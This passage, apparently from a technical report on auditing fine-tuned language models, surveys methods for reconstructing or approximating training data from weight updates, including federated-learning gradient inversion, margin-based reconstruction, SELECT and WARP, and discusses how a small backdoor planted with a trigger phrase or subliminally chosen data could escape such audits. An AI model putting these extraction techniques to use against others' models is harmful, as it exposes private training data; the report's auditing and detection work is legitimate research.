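A newer attack seems at first to remove both limits. The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) recovers whole sentences from the combined update of several clients, even when that update contains up to four times as many tokens as the model has dimensions. The attacker finds a few sentences, checks that their gradients are present in the update, subtracts those gradients to make the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats. In a test with 128 short film-review texts on Pythia-160M, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes found another 49.

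This subtraction needs the gradient of each recovered sentence at exactly the weights the client used. After many steps, each sentence has contributed to the update several times, at different weights that the auditor can't see, so subtracting its gradient at W₀ would leave a remainder. Even slight inaccuracy seems to prevent recovery, because every level of random noise that Shrikanth and colleagues added to the update reduced the number of recovered sentences from 100 to zero.

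They nevertheless report that recovery did not change across 20 FedAvg settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This is hard to reconcile with the noise result. Their description of the attack also defines each client's contribution as a gradient at the shared starting weights, which is FedSGD rather than FedAvg. The result is therefore weak evidence about long training runs. The attack also relies on the gradient of the embedding table, and the example adapter leaves that table frozen.

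### How Adam breaks the span

The grouping of tokens above works because plain SGD adds up gradients and multiplies them all by the same number. SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier gradients to each step, would preserve the span too. Adam does not, because it divides every entry by a different number:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)G_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)G_t²

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

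These operations apply to each entry separately. The running averages m and v start at zero, the hats mark a correction for this, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, the corrected averages are G₁ and G₁². Unless its gradient entry is extremely small, each weight therefore moves by η × G₁/|G₁|, or η times the sign of the entry, so entries of 4 and 0.004 produce the same movement.

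The two-token example from the span check had the gradient rows (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1). After one Adam step, the attacker sees only their signs, apart from the factor −η:

row 1 = (1, 1, 1)

row 2 = (−1, 1, −1)

These rows span the plane of vectors whose first and third entries are equal. The true inputs, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), are each 0.71 from this plane, so the span check rejects them. It accepts (0, 1, 0), which was not in the batch.

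The information may still be present. If a batch contained a single token, the signs of the gradient would reveal the sign of every entry in that token's vector, except that all the signs might be flipped. With 4,096 entries, these signs would almost certainly identify the token. For larger batches, nobody seems to have worked out a replacement for the span check. Zhu and colleagues mention that Adam might interfere with SME and leave the question open. The FedAvg derivation in *DAGER* assumes plain SGD, as NL-SME does.

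AdamW complicates recovery further by shrinking the weights slightly at every step, so the update also contains a multiple of the original weights, which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data.

### The example adapter after 1,875 steps

The example adapter fails every condition that the span check needs:

| Condition | Example adapter |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4,096 different token vectors in the first layer | 2 million tokens of text, which would normally include far more than 4,096 different ones |
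| Fewer than 4,096 token vectors in the second layer | Up to 2 million, each drifting over three epochs |
| As many directions in the update as there are token vectors | 16 |
| Known starting values for A | Unknown |
| Plain SGD | Adam |

The starting values matter because of how LoRA stores the update. Even with plain SGD, the final A would be

A_T = A₀ − ηs × (B₀ᵀG₁ + B₁ᵀG₂ + … + B_{T−1}ᵀG_T)

In the first layer, every row of the sum in brackets is a mixture of token vectors. But the auditor sees A_T, in which each of those mixtures has a row of unknown random numbers added to it. The rows of ΔW are combinations of the rows of A_T, so they contain the same random numbers. B starts at zero, so it has no random numbers added, but it holds only compressed versions of the tokens.

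Removing one obstacle would not be enough to make the span check work. If the developer had trained the full matrices with plain SGD, the auditor wouldn't face the rank limit, Adam or the unknown A₀, but 2 million token vectors would still fill the 4,096-dimensional space. Even without drift, only about 20 examples of 200 tokens would fit. The number of training steps would hardly matter for a fine-tune on 100 examples, because one epoch in batches of 16 takes seven steps. But an auditor still couldn't run the span check on that fine-tune if it used a rank-16 adapter and Adam.

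Researchers have recovered text verbatim only from short training runs. The longest run in *DAGER* trains full weight matrices for 80 steps on 16 short texts. The image attacks reach 250 steps on 50 small pictures, but recover them only approximately. Badiya and colleagues tested LoRA adapters trained for up to eight steps, with poor results. The example adapter takes 1,875 steps, about 23 times as many as the longest text experiment, and uses 625 times as many texts. In batches of eight, the same dataset would take 3,750 steps.

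### What intermediate checkpoints would restore

Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training in case the run crashes or a later version is worse. They rarely release these checkpoints with a public adapter, but an auditor who works inside the company or can demand files might get them. A federated server automatically receives something similar, the client's weights after every round.

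Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives the update for the steps in between. The auditor then knows the weights at both ends of a shorter path, with less drift and less data in each piece. For the example adapter, the pieces would contain:

| Interval between checkpoints | Examples per piece | Tokens per piece |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch (625 steps) | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 100 steps | 1,600 | 320,000 |
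| 10 steps | 160 | 32,000 |
| 1 step | 16 | 3,200 |

The number of tokens falls below 4,096 only if the developer saves a checkpoint at every step, which hardly any would do. Occasional checkpoints still help, because the auditor can subtract one saved A from a later one, which cancels the unknown A₀ and leaves only the changes that training produced.

A checkpoint made for resuming an interrupted run often includes Adam's running averages too. These could be more useful than the weights. The average m is a weighted sum of gradients, without the division that breaks the span. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the latest batch makes up 10% of the total weight and the last ten batches 65%. If the auditor has m for two consecutive steps, the exact gradient follows:

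G_t = (m_t − β₁m_{t−1}) / (1 − β₁)

For a LoRA adapter, this gives the exact gradients of A and B, so the rank limit remains.

In principle, though, a series of checkpoints could weaken even the rank limit when training repeats the same few examples. In the rank-1 example, two different values of B gave the rows (1, 2, 4) and (3, 0, 6), which together span the plane of the two true inputs, though neither does alone. Since B changes during training and the first-layer inputs do not, each new step on the same text can reveal another mixture of the same token vectors. A 200-token example that made up the whole batch for 20 steps could yield up to 320 mixtures from one matrix, enough in theory to span all 200 token vectors. However, B may change too slowly for the new mixtures to stand out from rounding error, and none of the attacks described here uses this approach. It would recover little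 more from the example adapter, because each text appears only three times, usually alongside a different set of 15 texts.

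## Can a training set be rebuilt from the finished weights alone?

The attacks described so far try to undo the training steps, which gets harder with every step the auditor cannot see. Another family of attacks uses only the final weights. If a network trains for long enough, these weights satisfy equations that involve the training data but not the path the weights took. An attacker can search for data that satisfy these equations.

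### The equations at the end of training

A network that sorts images into animals and vehicles can output a single number f(x), which is positive when it predicts an animal and negative when it predicts a vehicle. The label y is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, so the score y × f(x) is positive whenever the network classifies the image correctly. The usual loss for this task, log(1 + e^(−score)), never reaches zero, so even after the network gets every image right, training keeps raising the scores by enlarging the weights. By then, the images with the lowest scores account for nearly all of the remaining loss, so they determine how the weights change.

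*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) is the source of the theorem behind this. As the weights grow, their direction settles down, and weights W pointing in that direction satisfy

W = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇f(x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output (not its loss) on image i, computed at W. None of the multipliers λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero unless image i is tied for the lowest score. Such images lie "on the margin". The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps, a network that eventually classifies every training image correctly, and a homogeneous network, meaning that scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a fixed power of it.

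In the simplest case, f multiplies the two entries of x by two weights and adds the results, so its gradient is x itself. Suppose the training set is (2, 1) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1. Training settles on the direction (1, −1), where both examples score 1, and

(1, −1) = ½ × (2, 1) − 1½ × (0, 1)

A third example, (4, 1) with label +1, would score 3. Its multiplier would be zero and the final direction would be the same without it, so an attack based on this equation could not recover it.

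Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned the equation into an attack. The attacker makes up at least twice as many dummy images as the training set is likely to contain and gives half of them each label. The attacker then adjusts the images and the multipliers to reduce

‖W − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖² + penalties for negative λᵢ and impossible pixel values

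This needs only the finished weights and a rough upper limit on the number of images.

### What the search recovered

Haim and colleagues attacked small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 50 to 1,000 images. From a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they recovered dozens of somewhat noisy but clearly recognisable training images. The weights of only three or four first-layer neurons looked like training images by themselves. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, and larger training sets were harder to reconstruct.

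The networks had typically trained for a million passes over the data, starting from unusually small first-layer weights. Reconstruction quality was similar after 10,000 passes, and the attack also worked when training used batches of 50. But the results were poorer with ordinary starting weights, even for 10 or 50 images.

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, found a way around the small starting weights. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty of (c/2) × ‖W‖², to the loss. When training reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the data, so

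W = Σ λᵢ∇f(xᵢ), with λᵢ = −(1/c) × (rate at which example i's loss changes with the output)

This has the same form as before, but it holds for many loss functions and doesn't require the weights to grow forever. Examples that the network still fits poorly have larger multipliers and are easier to recover.

The attack still found only part of the data. Buzaglo and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if it scored at least 0.4 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Of 500 training images, they recovered 101 from a ten-class network and 40 from a two-class one. They also recovered some images from a network trained on 5,000.

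Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to fine-tuning in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They kept a large pre-trained image model frozen and trained a small classifier on its output vectors for 100 photographs. One search recovered the vectors from the classifier's weights, and a second looked for images that would produce those vectors. Many of the resulting images clearly resembled the training photographs, though some shared only the subject.

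Each attack produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate vectors, and turning one into an image took about half an hour. In earlier experiments, researchers picked the best candidates by comparing them with the real training data, which an attacker doesn't have. Oz and colleagues instead grouped similar candidates and turned one representative from each group into an image. An auditor would need a similar method.

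### How many weights does it take?

The equation for W gives one equation per weight. With p weights and n examples of D numbers each, the attacker has p equations and roughly n × D unknowns. Haim and colleagues suggested this count as an informal reason for their success. Their CIFAR-10 network had about 4.1 million weights, while 500 images contain about 1.5 million numbers.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) turned the count into a theorem for a simplified network in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*. The network's first layer is random and frozen, so only the second layer is trained. The frozen layer converts each input x into a list of p features, φ(x), and the output is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a trained weight. The gradient of the output with respect to those weights is therefore φ(x), whatever the weights are. If training starts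 from zero and minimises the squared error, the final weights are exactly a weighted sum of the training examples' features.

The theorem applies when p is much larger than n × D. If the features of n candidate inputs span those of all the training examples, every candidate must be close to a real training example. A second theorem shows that no two candidates copy the same example, but it covers only training sets of two examples.

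Both theorems assume that the attacker knows the whole span of the training features. A real attacker knows only one vector in that span, the trained weights. Iurada and colleagues therefore searched for inputs whose features could be combined to give that vector. The simplified network could fit the labels of 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 100 weights, but the reconstruction error did not begin to fall until the network had around 307,200 weights (n × D). With ten times as many weights, the search recovered the whole training set, although some runs returned images as photographic negatives.

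The same threshold appeared in ordinary two-layer networks and in deeper residual networks trained on 10 images, when p counted only the weights in the last layer. Iurada and colleagues also report success with a vision transformer. The attacker did not need to know the number of examples, since guessing too high only produced duplicates. Iurada and colleagues suspect that full recovery is impossible when p is much smaller than n × D, because the weights could not hold enough bits. The capacity estimate for adapters uses the same reasoning.

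In their tests on ordinary networks, Iurada and colleagues used the change in the last layer's weights during training. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, extended this to any set of weights. Their attacker minimises

‖ΔW − Σ αᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖²

with the gradients computed at the final weights. An auditor with the base and fine-tuned models has everything this formula requires. Each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by a weighted sum of output gradients, but at the weights of that moment. In the simplified network these gradients never change, so the formula is exact. In other networks it replaces the whole path with a single point, much as SME does.

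Tansley and colleagues prove that if the simplified network is wide enough, the search very probably finds an approximate copy of every training example, with an error smaller than the smallest distance between any two examples. The proof assumes that training has converged exactly and that the search finds the best possible solution.

The guarantee requires an extremely wide network. The formula for the width includes the fourth power of a ratio that is at least the number of training examples, so 100 examples contribute a factor of at least 100 million. The experiments succeeded with far smaller networks, which suggests that reconstruction needs much less width than the guarantee requires.

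Those experiments used 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images, or 100 artificial examples, and networks of two to five layers trained almost to zero loss. Tansley and colleagues also used the fact behind the span check, that the first layer's weight update lies in the span of the inputs. Searching only within this span roughly halved the network width needed for the artificial data. Using only the last layer's weights was much faster than using all the weights, and it worked better when the network was wide.

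### Different datasets with the same weights

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a single solution. In the linear example, the training set (2, 1) and (0, 1) led to the direction (1, −1). Replacing (2, 1) with (3, 2) gives the same result, because

(1, −1) = ⅓ × (3, 2) − 1⅔ × (0, 1)

and both examples again score 1. Even a single example, (½, −½) with label +1, would do.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that two-layer ReLU networks have a similar problem. As long as the same neurons stay active, every entry of ∇f(x) changes linearly with x. An attacker can therefore replace one example with two on opposite sides of it and split its multiplier between them without changing the sum. Merging two examples with the same label and the same active neurons into one point between them also leaves the sum unchanged.

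These substitutes can be very far from the real training data. Suppose every training input has a zero as its third entry. The weights of each first-layer neuron are then a combination of inputs with a zero there, so no neuron responds to that entry. The attacker could replace (2, 1, 0) with (2, 1, 100) and (2, 1, −100) and still satisfy the equations. Refael and colleagues prove that such datasets exist at any distance from the real one whenever the training inputs do not span the input space. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case because they are mostly black.

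Prior knowledge, such as the fact that a pixel lies between 0 and 1, rules out the entry of 100. Haim and colleagues used this knowledge both in the penalty and to choose the starting images. To test how much it mattered, Refael and colleagues secretly added a constant to every pixel before training and ran the attack without the penalty. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few training images. After a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

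In another test, on artificial data, they started the search at different distances from the origin. The final mismatch was between 330 and 332 each time, but the quality of the reconstructions varied greatly. This supports their argument, although a perfect solution would have a mismatch of zero, so the searches may just have stopped at different imperfect solutions.

They also conclude that better-trained networks are less vulnerable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions. These findings are compatible because closer convergence makes the equations more accurate, which helps an attacker with a good prior. It also allows false solutions to lie further from the data, which hurts an attacker with no prior.

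Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, worked out when the solution is unique for two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With the first power, the equations determine only one weighted sum of the training inputs, as in the linear example. With squares, they determine only a weighted sum of the products of the inputs' entries, so they can't distinguish the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) if all four inputs have the same label and multiplier.

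For cubes and higher powers, the equations determine every example on the margin, provided that the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the network is wide enough. Shen and colleagues call this width moderate, but cubes require at least D(D + 1)/2 neurons, where D is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10 that is 4.7 million, while the networks they attacked had 1,000 neurons per layer.

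The positive theorems don't contradict the negative one, because all of them fix the length of the inputs in advance. If (0.6, 0.8) must have length 1, the attacker cannot split it into two points on opposite sides of it, because at least one of them would be longer than 1. Nor can the attacker merge two different examples into a point between them, because that point would be shorter than 1. An attacker who knows the length therefore has prior knowledge about the training data.

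A unique solution can also be hard to find. When Shen and colleagues ran the original attack on a network trained on 500 images, the mismatch kept falling, but the reconstructed images improved at first and then got worse. Splitting a stuck candidate into two slightly different ones made the reconstructions improve again. But an attacker who cannot compare the results with the real data would not know when to stop.

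### What an auditor of text knows in advance

A fixed vocabulary gives an auditor of text a much stronger prior than a range of pixel values does. Splitting or merging tokens would almost always produce vectors outside that vocabulary, so most of the false solutions that Refael and colleagues describe disappear. The auditor also knows roughly what language looks like, and often what the fine-tune is supposed to do.

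The same prior also makes the search harder, as it did in gradient inversion. Morris and colleagues dismiss this approach for text because it has to carry gradients back to the input, which discrete tokens don't allow. Rounding adjusted vectors to the nearest token would avoid this problem, but it worked poorly in the early text attacks.

Testing candidates one at a time, as in the span check, would also work poorly because the equation sums over the whole training set. One correct sentence among 10,000 would barely reduce the mismatch. A language model could propose plausible sentences, but it would be least likely to propose the odd strings that an auditor may most want to find.

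### From small classifiers to language-model fine-tunes

Even with a good search method, an ordinary fine-tune would not satisfy the equations. The example adapter is trained for three passes through its data, while the tests by Haim and colleagues and by Oz and colleagues used at least 10,000. The margin theorem also requires the model to get every training example right, which for a language model means ranking the correct next token first at every position. No model can do this if two training texts begin with the same words and then continue differently, however long it trains.

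The theorem also applies to weights that have grown so much that their starting values no longer matter. Fine-tuning usually changes the base weights only slightly, so the final weights mostly reflect the original training. The version based on ΔW avoids this problem, but it requires either gradients that stay nearly constant or a training path short enough for one point on it to represent the whole.

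The weight-decay version doesn't help much. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so if training converged, the decay would balance Adam's rescaled gradients rather than the plain sum in the equation. With full fine-tuning, the decay also pulls the weights toward zero rather than the base model.

A low rank affects this attack less directly than it affects the span check, by reducing the number of equations available rather than the number of directions. Since the auditor doesn't know the starting value of A, only the change in B is fully known, which leaves about 4.2 million numbers for the example adapter. If each token counts as 4,096 unknowns, the threshold is 1,024 tokens, or about five examples out of 10,000. The image experiments that recovered all 100 images used four to ten times as many weights as the threshold. At that ratio, the example adapter would have enough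 weights for about one example at most.

This count may be too strict for text. A token is a choice from a vocabulary, not 4,096 independent numbers, so the dataset arguably has only 2 million unknowns. By that count, there are enough equations. However, the law of data reconstruction concerns continuous inputs, and its proof gives no threshold for discrete ones.

The architecture is probably a smaller obstacle. Language models are not homogeneous, because they have connections that skip layers and, with LoRA, frozen weights. But Haim and colleagues obtained good reconstructions from a network that was not homogeneous either, and Iurada and colleagues succeeded with residual networks.

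None of these papers tests the method on a language-model fine-tune. Haim and colleagues (2022) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2023) named text as a future direction, and Refael and colleagues (2025) left large language models to future work. Refael and colleagues also describe an attack by Loo and colleagues (2023) that targets fine-tuned models, but its proof assumes an infinitely wide network and inputs of exactly equal length. A fairer first test on text would be a full fine-tune on a few dozen short sentences, trained with plain gradient descent until the model has memorised them. Success on that test would still be far from recovering the example adapter's training data.

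## Can auditors find similar data, or estimate the mixture, when the text is out of reach?

An auditor who cannot rebuild the training text can still use the weight update to find similar text elsewhere. The auditor collects a large pool of documents, computes the model's gradient on each one, and keeps those that would have pushed the weights in the direction they actually moved. Because the candidates are existing texts, the auditor doesn't have to find the words by gradual adjustment, but can only find what is in the pool.

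The basic measurement is an alignment score:

alignment(x) = −G(x) · ΔW

G(x) is the gradient on document x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient. A positive score means a training step on x would have moved the weights partly in the same direction as the fine-tune did.

A low adapter rank should harm this score less than it harms the span check. Suppose the developer used plain SGD and A stayed close to its random starting value A₀. The earlier formulas then give

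ΔW ≈ −ηs² × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T) × A₀ᵀA₀

The last factor projects each row of the summed gradient onto r random directions. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so a document whose gradient resembles the sum should still tend to score higher than one whose gradient doesn't. With 16 directions, the score from a single matrix is rough, but the auditor can add up the scores from all 64 matrices. This argument is theoretical. The tests of SELECT and WARP, the two alignment methods below, don't include LoRA adapters.

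### How SELECT works

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris and colleagues turn this idea into a method called SELECT. Ideally, an auditor would train the base model on every possible dataset and see which one leads to the final weights. SELECT replaces this impossible search with five steps:

1. Label the pool. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, the auditor uses it to label the pool documents.
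2. Create in-between checkpoints by averaging the base and final weights in different proportions. These lie on the same straight line that SME uses, and they stand in for the later stages of training.
3. Compute each document's gradient at each checkpoint, for the last layer only, which saves a lot of memory.
4. Shorten each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection.
5. Build the selection greedily. The auditor repeatedly adds the document that best aligns the total gradient of the selection with the weight update.

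The last step prevents the selection from filling up with near-copies. Suppose ΔW points along (1, 1). Two almost identical documents would each move the weights by (3, 1), and a third would move them by (0, 2), so their alignment scores are 4, 4 and 2. Choosing the two documents with the highest scores gives a total of (6, 2), which points away from the direction of ΔW. Choosing one of the near-copies and the third document gives (3, 3), which points in the same direction as ΔW.

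(The formula in the paper simply adds up the alignment scores, so it would prefer the two near-copies by 8 to 6. The greedy method performed so much better than taking the highest scores that the actual program presumably adjusts for the length of the total.)

The third step would have to change for the example adapter. In that step, Morris and colleagues appear to mean the output layer, which converts the final vectors into predictions. The adapter changes only query and value matrices, so there is no output-layer update to match. The auditor would have to compute gradients for those matrices instead, which takes more computation.

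### How well the substitute data work

The fine-tunes in these tests were similar in length to the example adapter's. Morris and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 examples for three epochs with Adam, but cut the texts to 64 tokens. They then chose 1,000 documents from a pool of 10,000, trained the base model on the selection, and measured how well it performed the original task.

The classification experiments used GPT-2 Medium and a pool of Wikipedia passages. AG News has four news topics, DBPedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, and IMDB has positive and negative film reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent.

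| Training data | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the pool | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Documents with the highest scores | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Real data (10,000 examples) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

SELECT closes about 64% of the gap between random and real data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. That is a good result for a method that uses none of the real data, especially since the set it selects is only a tenth as large.

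But some of the accuracy comes from the labels. Training on random Wikipedia passages already gives 65.6% accuracy on AG News, where guessing would give 25%, because the fine-tuned model labelled the passages and its labels reflect what it learned, whatever the passages are about.

The language modelling test has no such labels, so it uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better. With a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion weights and web pages from the MSMARCO dataset, random documents gave a perplexity of 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30, and the real data gave 2.01. With the 1-billion-weight version, the perplexities were 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15, respectively.

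Choosing the pool documents with the lowest perplexity, a much simpler method that uses no gradients, did nearly as well as SELECT on the smaller model (2.63 versus 2.61). SELECT had a clearer advantage on the larger model, where the simpler method gave 2.76.

Adam makes the span check unusable but only weakens the alignment score. In a separate test on the smaller model, SELECT reached a perplexity of 1.97 when the original fine-tune used SGD, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, compared with 3.42 for random documents.

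### A similar effect does not require similar text

Morris and colleagues also measured how much the selected documents resembled the real ones. They converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the optimal transport distance, the least average movement needed to turn one collection of vectors into the other. In the 3-billion-weight test, this distance was 1.331 for random documents and 1.329 for SELECT. By this measure, SELECT's documents were about as far from the real data as a random sample, even though they train a similar model. The overlap in vocabulary didn't improve either.

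The paper's explanation, that the pool was already very similar to the training data, is hard to accept. When Morris and colleagues replaced a selection with real training examples in another test, the distance fell to 0.685, about half as much. The Llama distances are also higher than those for AG News (1.11 for random documents and 1.07 for SELECT), where the pool was Wikipedia and the real data were news articles. These comparisons are rough because the datasets differ. The paper also contradicts itself about whether MSMARCO was the pool or the training data.

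The choice of pool matters a great deal. The next table shows SELECT's accuracy with different pools.

| Original task | Pool from the same dataset | Wikipedia passages | Web pages | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.8 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 36.3 |
| DBPedia | 60.3 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 11.3 |
| IMDB | 75.6 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 67.5 |

SELECT did little better than guessing on AG News and DBPedia when it had only film reviews to choose from. Wikipedia passages worked almost as well for AG News as other AG News articles did. An auditor therefore can't conclude from high accuracy that the pool contains the kind of text the developer used.

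Morris and colleagues also mixed the real training examples into the pool. As these examples grew from about 10% to 90% of the pool, accuracy rose and the distance fell, and they suggest that an attacker may be able to locate leaked training data this way. But even a random selection would contain more real examples as their share of the pool grew. They don't report how many of the selected documents were real, which would be a more useful figure.

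Data with the same effect can even look unrelated to that effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for choosing preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. The method starts with a prompt describing a trait. It scores each pair by how much the prompt raises a model's preference for the better answer over the worse one, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. These pairs appear to have nothing to do with the trait, but training on them produces it, even in models unrelated to the one that did the scoring. An auditor who reads such data, or finds a good substitute for it, could still miss the trait it produces.

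Suppose 20 of the example adapter's 10,000 examples plant a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase, and the rest are ordinary customer chats. The auditor's pool contains many customer chats but not the phrase. SELECT would return customer chats, and a model trained on them might perform the official task nearly as well as the original. If the task involved labels, the labels wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because no document in the pool would trigger it.

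SELECT also returns as many documents as the auditor asks for, however poor the match. The auditor could calculate how much of ΔW the selection fails to explain, but after 1,875 steps of Adam, even the real data would leave a large part unexplained, and the contribution of 20 examples would be hard to see in it. Adding known types of harmful data to the pool would help only if the auditor guessed the right type. Otherwise, the auditor has to study the model's behaviour directly.

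### Estimating the shares of known domains

Sometimes the auditor has a list of the kinds of data that may have gone into a fine-tune and wants to know the proportions. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these from the base and final weights. The auditor needs a few labelled examples of each kind of data, but not the real training examples.

WARP starts with 15 interpolated checkpoints. At each checkpoint W_t, the auditor computes a score for each labelled example:

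score(x, t) = −G(x at W_t) · v_t / ‖v_t‖, where v_t = W_final − W_t

The auditor divides the alignment score by the remaining distance to the final weights, rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, and averages them within each domain. For four domains, this gives a table of 4 × 15 numbers.

The auditor can then turn this table into shares in two ways. The simpler way is to average each row and apply a softmax, which makes the results positive and scales them to sum to 1. The other is to train a small neural network to predict the shares, using examples the auditor creates by fine-tuning the base model on many mixtures with known proportions.

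Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using four labelled datasets with three to ten classes. They treated each class as a domain, so two domains can be as similar as two-star and three-star reviews. For each dataset, they fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples. In each round, they trained the small network on 32 of these mixtures and tested it on the other eight.

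The table shows the mean absolute error, averaged over the four datasets. An error of 0.046 means the estimated share of a domain was off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting examples whose loss fell sharply | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
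| WARP with a trained network, interpolated checkpoints | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP's best averages are 27% and 26% lower than the counting method's, although the paper's text gives 35% and 30%. Despite these averages, the counting method was more accurate than WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The paper's claim that the softmax version outperforms every baseline is true of the GPT-2 average but not the BERT average.

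Mean absolute error can make results with many domains look better than they are, because each domain's share is small. On the ten-class Yahoo dataset, WARP's error for GPT-2 was 0.063. Half the sum of the ten errors is 0.315, so the estimate assigned 31.5% of the data to the wrong domain. Assuming equal shares would have misassigned 34.5%.

Surprisingly, interpolated checkpoints worked better than real ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a "smoothness gap". Real training follows a noisy path because each batch is different and the learning rate changes, whereas interpolation gives a steady path that the small network can learn from more easily. But smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because when they interpolated along an arc, which is just as smooth, the results were worse than with real checkpoints (0.130 for BERT and 0.172 for GPT-2).

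The consistency of straight-line checkpoints may also help. Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each fine-tune, so a given real checkpoint could be near the end of one path and halfway along another, while a straight-line checkpoint is always the same fraction of the way along. The small network would have had difficulty learning to correct for such differences from only 32 training mixtures. Whatever the reason, the result helps auditors because they rarely have the real checkpoints.

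### How small a harmful share could WARP miss?

If WARP had the same average error on the example adapter as on BERT, its estimates would be off by 460 of the 10,000 examples on average, or by 1,040 if it had the same error as on GPT-2. Auditors would have difficulty telling a harmful domain smaller than the average error from one that is absent.

An auditor who wants few false alarms needs a wider margin. The paper's average squared errors are 0.005 for BERT and 0.023 for GPT-2, with square roots of about 0.07 and 0.15. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an auditor who wanted to flag only 5% of harmless fine-tunes would have to set the alarm at an estimated harmful share of about 12% for BERT or 25% for GPT-2. That is 1,200 or 2,500 examples out of 10,000, and the auditor would still miss a harmful share of exactly that size half the time.

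These thresholds may be too pessimistic, because errors could be smaller for domains that make up almost none of the data. But even WARP's best result, an error of 0.022 for BERT on Yelp reviews, corresponds to 220 examples, while the hypothetical backdoor used only 20.

The auditor's list of domains would also need to include the harmful data. WARP's estimated shares always add up to 100%, so it divides any unlisted data among the listed domains. If malware isn't listed, WARP could estimate that a dataset of 10% malware and 90% customer chats is a mixture of chats and ordinary code.

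### Other ways to read the mixture

An auditor can also train a network to infer the training data directly from the weights, without computing gradients on example texts. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained 2,000 rank-4 adapters for a language model with 1.5 billion weights, each on a random subset of 19 sources of science exam questions. The best network predicted whether a given source was in an adapter's training data with 62.5% accuracy, not far above chance. For adapters trained for an image generator, a similar network predicted which of ten classes of picture were present with 90.4% accuracy. The language task may be harder partly because science questions from different exams are similar.

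*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) uses networks to predict the whole training mixture from the weights. These networks account for the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function, and their errors were 25% lower than those of earlier networks of this type. However, the paper describes its tests as small-scale stand-ins for questions about the models that companies release. In early results from an ongoing project, the workshop study *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuned weights capture information about their training sets, and that the final weights are sometimes predictable from a partly finished fine-tune.

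Auditors may learn more about a dataset from the model's output than from its weights. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) identified the domain of an unfamiliar dataset in 64% of cases from generated text, but in only 42% from simple weight statistics. Guessing would give 20%.

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mix of domains in a model's original training data from text the model generates. It classifies the text by domain, then corrects for the classifier's known mistakes. For example, if the text contains only code and mathematics, a classifier might recognise 90% of the code but mistake 20% of the mathematics for code. If it labels 41% of the text as code, the true share of code, p, satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.41, so p is 30%.

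The estimates overlapped with the documented mixtures by 79% to 95% for six broad domains, 62% to 66% for 17 domains, and 30% for 87 programming languages. Auditors can probably expect a similar trade-off between detail and accuracy for fine-tunes, though a fine-tuned model's output also reflects what the base model learned.

### Estimating the number of examples

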